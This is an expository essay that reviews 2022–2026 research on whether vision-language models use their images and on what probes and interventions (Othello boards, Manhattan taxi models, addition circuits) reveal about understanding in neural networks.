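Removing the whole picture can't show which parts of it a model uses. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on pictures with parts removed or altered, mainly using POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. The models were right 94% to 98% of the time with intact pictures and 50% to 57% of the time without a picture, which is close to guessing. With three-quarters of the picture blacked out, they were still right 76% to 81% of the time.

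The researchers conclude that accuracy on such tests is a poor measure of whether a model uses fine visual detail. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence against the models than it may appear. A quarter of a photograph can be enough to recognise a baseball field, and someone who recognises one can reasonably guess that the full picture includes a glove. To judge the models, we would need to know how well people do with the same blacked-out pictures.

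A more specific test is to hide only the object in question. When the researchers blacked out the object along its exact outline, the models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time. This result is also hard to interpret, because a glove-shaped black patch suggests a glove. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, making "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, which is the study's best evidence that models often answer from the surrounding scene. Replacing the object did change many of their answers, though, since they had answered "yes" for at least 93% of the original pictures.

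Hiding the object can also affect a model without changing its answer. The researchers measured the decision margin, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). If this margin falls from 5 to 1, the probability of yes drops from about 99% to 73%, but the model still answers yes, so its accuracy stays the same.

In a further experiment, the models could also answer "unknown". Six of the seven never did when there was no picture, but two of those six did about 80% of the time when the picture was mostly random noise. These two could apparently detect a bad picture but not a missing one, which fits the idea that training never taught them how to respond when there is no picture.

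### Errors of perception and errors of knowledge

A model can also see a picture correctly and give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these errors from failures of recognition with a series of checks. In one example, a photograph shows the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, and the question is where the complex is. The model answers "Beijing". When asked whether this is the Mukden Palace, the model says it is the Forbidden City, so it has failed to recognise the building.

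To pass the recognition check, a model had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked the question again with the name included. A correct answer suggests that the model had stored the fact but hadn't connected it with the picture, while a second wrong answer suggests that it lacked the fact. The table gives the range across four open models.

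| Result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

Even the best model answered only 21% of the questions about plants and animals correctly at the first attempt, and 35% of the others. These rates are low partly because the researchers dropped every question that any of the four models could answer when shown a blank white picture.

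Missing knowledge was usually the most common problem, so a wrong answer about a picture often isn't evidence of poor vision. But the recognition check is fairly easy because it supplies the name. Davidson and colleagues found that models can often recognise a fact before they can produce it, so some models may have passed the check without being able to name the plant themselves. The middle row may therefore include some failures of recognition.

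*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another possibility, in which a model recognises what an image shows but follows the wording anyway. In its example, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The sentence by itself suggests volleyball. The researchers tested four models and took the cases in which a model kept a wrong word like this even when given the photograph. In 64% to 93% of these cases, the model correctly answered yes to a question such as whether the photograph showed soccer.

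However, "yes" was also the right answer to all the questions about what the picture did show. When the right answer was "no", as with "Are the women playing volleyball?", the models passed only 16% to 30% of the time. A model that tends to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern without having seen the soccer. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the same models passed 53% to 61% of the time when they had corrected their first guess after seeing the photograph.

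### Can a mirage happen when the picture is there?

If a model gives the same answer with and without a picture, its output can't show whether it used the picture when it had one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of picture use in the internal activity of two open models. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead responded that it needed one. By rewording questions slightly, they found pairs of responses with opposite labels for the same picture and nearly the same question.

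They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's activity while the picture is present. On questions about medical scans, the probe was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. The researchers hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and another in which it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that.

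The labels can't show that a model ignored its picture, though. If it answers "yellow" with and without a photograph of a banana, the response counts as mirage-like even if the model took the colour from the photograph. The probe may be detecting which questions the model would answer without a picture. To find out whether the picture influenced the answer, researchers would have to change the picture, or the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the answer changes.

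### Expectation in people, and a fairer test

People answer from expectation too. We read past misprints because we expect the correct word, and many people accept that Moses took the animals onto the Ark, though the story is about Noah. On *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% without the pictures, when guessing would give about 26%. The paper attributes this to ruling out options and using general knowledge, as students do when they lack some of the information. This is a sensible way to take an exam, and it would be fine for a model to do it if it also reported that the picture was missing, as most students surely would. Researchers could find out how much of the score comes from ordinary exam technique by giving people the same questions without the pictures.

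A fairer test of vision would include a run in which the pictures are removed without warning the model, and would account for guessing. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) adds the reverse check, in which the model gets the picture and the answer options but no question. Any success above chance must then come from something other than understanding the question. Rewording the questions helps to show whether a model depends on a particular phrase. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) does this, and reports that removing the picture lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest wording.

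Pairs of pictures that have different answers to the same question also help. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a kettle in each of two photographs of a kitchen, one with a kettle and one without, and gets a mark only if both answers are right. A model that gives the same answer both times will never get a mark, even if it has learned what kitchens usually contain. One that guesses at random will get a mark a quarter of the time. New, unpublished pictures would reduce the chance that the answers were in the training data.

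A recent test that included the newest models meets several of these conditions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 open-ended questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 53.6%. Without the images and videos it got 6.6%, mostly on questions with only two plausible answers. Its mirage score is therefore about 12%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. GPT-6 Astra clearly used the images and videos on this test, but the two tests are too different for the comparison to show that newer models rely more on images.

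People got 93.1%. Keeping only questions on which human reviewers agreed favours people somewhat, but a gap of nearly 40 points is too large to dismiss. The researchers attributed 53% of the models' errors to perception, such as missing a decisive visual cue, 41% to inferring something the picture didn't show, and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct observations. The models in Vo and colleagues' study failed mostly for lack of knowledge, but this test excluded questions that require specialised knowledge. So the main cause of a vision model's errors depends heavily on what the test asks, and one overall score can't show whether a model failed to see something or didn't know enough about it.

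## What the insides of models show about understanding

Any information a model gets from a picture or a text must pass through its activity, the numbers that travel from layer to layer. Researchers can record all of these numbers, run the model again on the same input, and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies models this way, relies heavily on two methods. Researchers use probes to test whether they can read a piece of information from the activity, and interventions to test whether changing the activity also changes the model's behaviour.

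### Reading the activity and changing it

Suppose we want to know whether a language model keeps track of who has to pay for repairs under a lease. We run it on thousands of leases, record its activity at one layer, and label each record "tenant" or "landlord". We then train a probe to predict the label from the activity alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers in the model's activity, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a single number that it also learns. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "tenant" and a negative one "landlord". If the probe is right about leases that it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about who pays.

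This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The text of the lease contains the same information, so a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the answer itself from traces of the text in the model's activity. A linear probe is too simple to work out much itself, but it may detect something other than who pays. If tenants usually pay for repairs in commercial leases and seldom in residential ones, the probe may only detect that a lease is commercial. And even if the model does record who pays, it may never use that record.

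An intervention can test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. We take a lease under which the tenant pays for repairs, shift the model's internal activity until the probe's score turns negative, and ask the model who has to fix the roof. If it now says the landlord does, this part of the activity can control the answer. We should also shift the activity by the same amount in random directions, because any large enough shift might change the answer.

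### The Othello board

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so anyone reading the list of moves must follow the whole game to know who owns a square. The researchers chose Othello because it has too many possible games to memorise but fairly simple rules.

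The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or saw a board, but its predictions were nearly always legal. This was still true when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of all possible games, and tested the model on those games.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many mistakes, but probes that were themselves small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. These probes might have been computing the board from the moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reports that such probes failed on an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network received the same moves, so that explanation is less likely.

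*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, reports a simpler encoding of the board. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. This encoding suits the task because a legal move always traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour is moving.

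Both teams also edited the model's activity to flip or erase a disc on its internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, although the list of moves it had been given was unchanged. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model was using a record of the board and can't have been recalling games from its training.

But Nanda and colleagues found that the model seemed to rely on the record less in the last few moves of a game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes later work that found many narrow rules in the model. One updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

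In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples. So the original result wasn't limited to one small network. But Yuan and Søgaard trained these models on Othello too, so their results don't show that a chatbot trained on ordinary text keeps a similar record of a lease.

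### Taxi routes and impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubt that predicting legal next steps shows much about a model's grasp of its subject. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, 1,000 rows and no winner, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

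Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the island as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned each ride into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the streets. All three predicted legal turns almost every time. Given a start and destination that it hadn't seen together, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

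The researchers next tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. Some streets on the resulting maps pointed in impossible directions, and others would have to pass above neighbouring streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the same rate as the random-walk model made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

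The researchers drew these maps from the models' outputs, though, not from their internal activity. A probe trained on that activity identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time for all three models. Yet when the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal detours, the two models trained on shortest routes completed only 8% and 3% of their routes legally. A probe can therefore succeed on a model that fails when conditions change.

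### A second look inside the taxi model

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked more closely inside the random-walk model, the one whose map Vafa and colleagues had printed, and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time.

They also tested whether the model used this information. In each of 200 cases, they changed the recorded position to a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. In 93% of cases, the model then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they inserted random intersections, and never when they changed nothing. They also found activity that indicated the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made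 legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The table compares the three models. The second and third columns come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Position read correctly, average over rides | Routes completed legally with 10% random detours | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Intersections where changing the position usually worked |
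|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 8% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Shortest, varied | 92% | 3% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 94.0% |

The second and fourth columns measure different things, so the results for the first two models are compatible. An average over rides counts busy intersections many times, so it can hide poor results at quiet ones. The two teams also read the models' internal activity in different ways. The newer study changes the conclusion about only one of the three models, and the other two still seem to lack a good map.

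The random-walk model's errors come mainly from misrepresenting the taxi's position. The model represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°, so a signal for one intersection also registers at roughly two-thirds strength (cos 48° ≈ 0.67) for the intersection with the closest direction. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that doesn't exist where the taxi is.

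Most of these confusions are harmless because the overlapping intersections tend to have the same legal turns. The serious ones occur mostly when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and has at least 20 left. Only 0.1% of positions in training met these conditions, compared with 5.4% when the researchers repeated the test that produced the impossible map. These errors aren't scattered at random, which may be why random errors did not produce a similar map.

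To confirm the explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of legal routes in that test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with frequent hostile detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The second improvement is modest, so something else must also limit how well the model handles detours.

A model can also navigate better without having a better map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Jayden Teoh and colleagues found that adding layers helped taxi models much more than widening the layers did. Beckmann and colleagues tested a random-walk model of this deep, narrow shape. Its map was about as good as the larger model's, but it lost its position a third as often and succeeded on 77.5% of the detour tests.

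These results also affect how we should interpret a test that Vafa and colleagues gave to large language models. GPT-4 solved every simple seating puzzle they set. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and not after the other. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign of an incoherent world model. The taxi model often failed the equivalent test, in which two routes lead to the same intersection. Yet in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including 94 that failed, its activity correctly identified that intersection. GPT-4's inconsistency is a weakness, but we can't tell from it what GPT-4 represents.

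### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models literally understand some things. They take understanding to be grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of it, each with its own mechanism.

The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, connects different appearances of the same thing. A model does this with a feature, a direction in its activity that represents something. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes, although we can learn little from a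 setting this extreme about how the feature works in ordinary conversations.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Each block of a language model contains an attention layer followed by a layer that processes one token at a time. The weights in this second layer can link the feature for the bridge to one for San Francisco, so that activating the bridge feature also activates the other. These links are fixed after training, but the Othello model shows that a model can also track facts that change while it runs.

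The top tier, principled understanding, connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a general procedure. The best example is the small network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get new sums right.

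The researchers found that the network treats numbers as rotations. To add 55 and 71, it combines 55/113 of a turn with 71/113 of a turn. The result is 126/113, which is one full turn and 13/113 of another, so the answer is 13. The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is how many times faster than the basic clock a circle turns. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. On a faster circle, say k = 40, 12 and 14 score only −0.61. That circle almost confuses 13 with 30, which scores 0.99, but 30 scores just 0.59 on the slow circle. By adding up the scores from five circles, the network makes the right answer stand out.

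This network only added numbers. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of good and poor mechanisms working at the same time in large models, as in Claude's parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. When a Claude model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes sports in general, and another promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Studies from 2025 found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override this circuit. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it had absurd premises, such as the claim that all apples are vegetations.

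Another 2025 study, by Jack Merullo and colleagues, tried to separate a model's good mechanisms from its poor ones by removing the parts of its weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. This supports Beckmann and Queloz's view that we should ask which mechanism produces a particular answer, instead of whether the whole model understands.

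### Freeborn's conditions

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, sets out conditions that could apply to any system, including a person. A system has what he calls systematic understanding of some property of a target if:

1. it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
2. this model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the target;
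4. the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For the second condition, Freeborn asks whether the system has compressed the data. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of a full list of the data, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever we still have to list once we have the hypothesis. LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, compresses nothing. EQUATION does, if its formula is close enough to the measurements.

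This is harder to apply to a neural network. A full table for the 113-hour clock has 12,769 answers and takes about 87,000 bits. Freeborn's version of the adding network has roughly 400,000 weights, so writing it out would take more space than the table. He must therefore mean the shortest description of what the network has learned. Nobody knows how to calculate that in general, so he relies on indirect signs, such as most of the network's scores coming from a few frequencies.

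One of Freeborn's examples is an imaginary machine that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. He built two versions and trained them on observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe, including 12 dates when Mars was opposite the Sun. The first fits curves to the planet's position over time. It reproduces the observations and captures patterns such as the way Mars sometimes seems to move backwards, but it has no representation of an orbit. Freeborn credits it with minimal understanding. Even that may be too much credit, because a flexible curve can pass through a few points without capturing any pattern. A test on dates left out of training would be better evidence.

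The second version assumes, as Kepler did, that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, and uses training only to find the right ellipse. It estimates the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, compared with a modern value of about 0.093. Its figure for the length of the Martian year is right to within about a day. Freeborn thinks this version understands more, because it derives the positions from a simple model. But he built Kepler's main idea into it, and he accepts that people may disagree about how much credit the network deserves.

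He thinks current networks usually resemble the first version more than the second. According to his "fractured understanding hypothesis", they capture real patterns, but through many separate rules that each work in a limited area. Their internal variables often don't match the natural ones for the subject, and the networks rarely derive what they do from a few general principles. This would explain how a model can succeed at a hard task and fail at an apparently easier one.

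The hypothesis fits much of the evidence, including a 2025 study that found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of shortcuts. But Freeborn doesn't apply his conditions to language models in general. He thinks we would first have to ask whether such a model understands language, and then, separately, whether that gives it an understanding of the world. The taxi model also shows that uneven performance isn't enough to infer a patchwork. It had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, which led to errors that seemed to come from a broken map.

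### Representations that a model doesn't use

Critics of these accounts can object that a correct internal model isn't understanding if it doesn't affect what the system does. Chen and colleagues raised this problem with their example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who always misapplies it. Beckmann and Queloz accept the point and require a feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour. Freeborn's fourth condition has much the same effect.

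Some impressive probe results don't meet these conditions. Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the taxi model's activity, but they say they haven't shown that the model uses these coordinates. They also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can learn a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

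But an intervention shows only that a model can use a representation in the situations researchers test. A model might use its record of who pays for repairs when someone asks about the roof, but ignore it when drafting a letter to the landlord. A representation can guide behaviour more or less often, and neither account gives a threshold for calling this understanding.

### Who decides which structures count?

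Researchers also have to choose what to look for. In the same model, the linear probes for black and white discs did badly, while those for the player's and the opponent's discs were almost perfect. A researcher who had tried only the first kind might have concluded that the model had no simple record of the board.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares the Othello board to a jet stream in a climate model. An expert can find the jet stream in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply that the board is easy to read, that changing it changes the Othello model's moves, and that its internal layout resembles the real one, with neighbouring squares represented by similar directions. The last point is weaker than the others because the method may have produced part of the pattern. As Beckmann and Queloz mention, Li and colleagues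 found a fainter version of this layout even when they trained probes on randomly scrambled moves.

Freeborn accepts that what counts as preserving a target's structure depends on our interests. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because our interests determine which features we ask about, not whether the representation is accurate about them. A map of the London Underground is accurate about connections and inaccurate about distances, whichever we ask about.

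A bigger problem is deciding what counts as part of the system. In another of Freeborn's examples, a network learns the shape of a torus, a doughnut shape, from the values of a formula at 262,144 points. The surface it learns has one hole, so Freeborn credits it with understanding this property of a torus. But separate software draws the surface and counts the hole. Freeborn includes that software in the system when he describes the example, but in a footnote he calls the drawing program a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, nothing in the system derives the number of holes, and the example fails his fourth condition.

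He does limit what we may count as part of a system. Any added software must be fixed in advance, run automatically, and contribute to what the system itself can do. These rules prevent researchers from adding software after the fact to make a network look good. But they don't require us to include the software, so in a case like this the answer still depends on which system we ask about.

### Why inspect machines and not people?

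Beckmann and Queloz argue that good performance, as on the bar exam, is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person, because models have a huge capacity to store memorised answers and shortcuts. They therefore think it is fair to demand more of machines than of colleagues, whom we credit with understanding contracts without scanning their brains.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but they think people differ from models in being able to override shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things. This describes good scientists better than it describes most people most of the time. If neuroscientists found that a competent lawyer's brain used a motley mix of mechanisms, few people would stop saying that she understands contracts. It would be inconsistent to deny that a model understands *just because* its mechanisms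 are mixed. A better reason to inspect a model is that we know less about when its good performance will stop than we do about a person's.

Looking inside a model can also count in its favour, as it did for the taxi model trained on random walks. Critics who say a model lacks some representation should be as willing to look for it as defenders are. Centaur's critics, for example, inferred from the type of network it is that a representation was missing.

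### Which accounts this evidence can settle

On a model-based account, probes and interventions can settle whether a system understands something if we first specify which structure it needs and how it has to use it. They come close to settling this for the board in Othello. To settle whether a chatbot understands contract law, researchers would need to specify how rights, duties and exceptions fit together, find that structure in the model, and show that it guides the model's answers across many kinds of contract. The features and circuits found so far in large models are much smaller than such a structure.

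On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what a system can do, so examining its internals can't settle whether it understands. But doing so can help testers decide what to try. Someone who knows that the taxi model loses track of its position late in long rides can test it there instead of waiting for it to fail. Examining internals can also separate competence from performance. The taxi model made more legal turns when researchers strengthened its position signal, so its map could support better driving than the model usually produced. Someone who holds an ability-based account would still have to decide whether to judge the model with or without this help.

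If understanding requires the right causal history, researchers can't establish it from a model's internal activity alone, because a network that got the same weights by chance would look identical inside. They would also need the model's training records. If an internal state gets its function from training, as Mollo and Millière think, researchers can intervene on the state to learn what it does now and use the records to check whether training shaped it to do this.

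If understanding requires experience, neither method can settle whether a model understands. Researchers can find a feature for pain and show that it changes what a model writes, but they have no agreed internal sign of experience to look for. With Othello, by contrast, the rules and the list of moves determine what board the probe should find.
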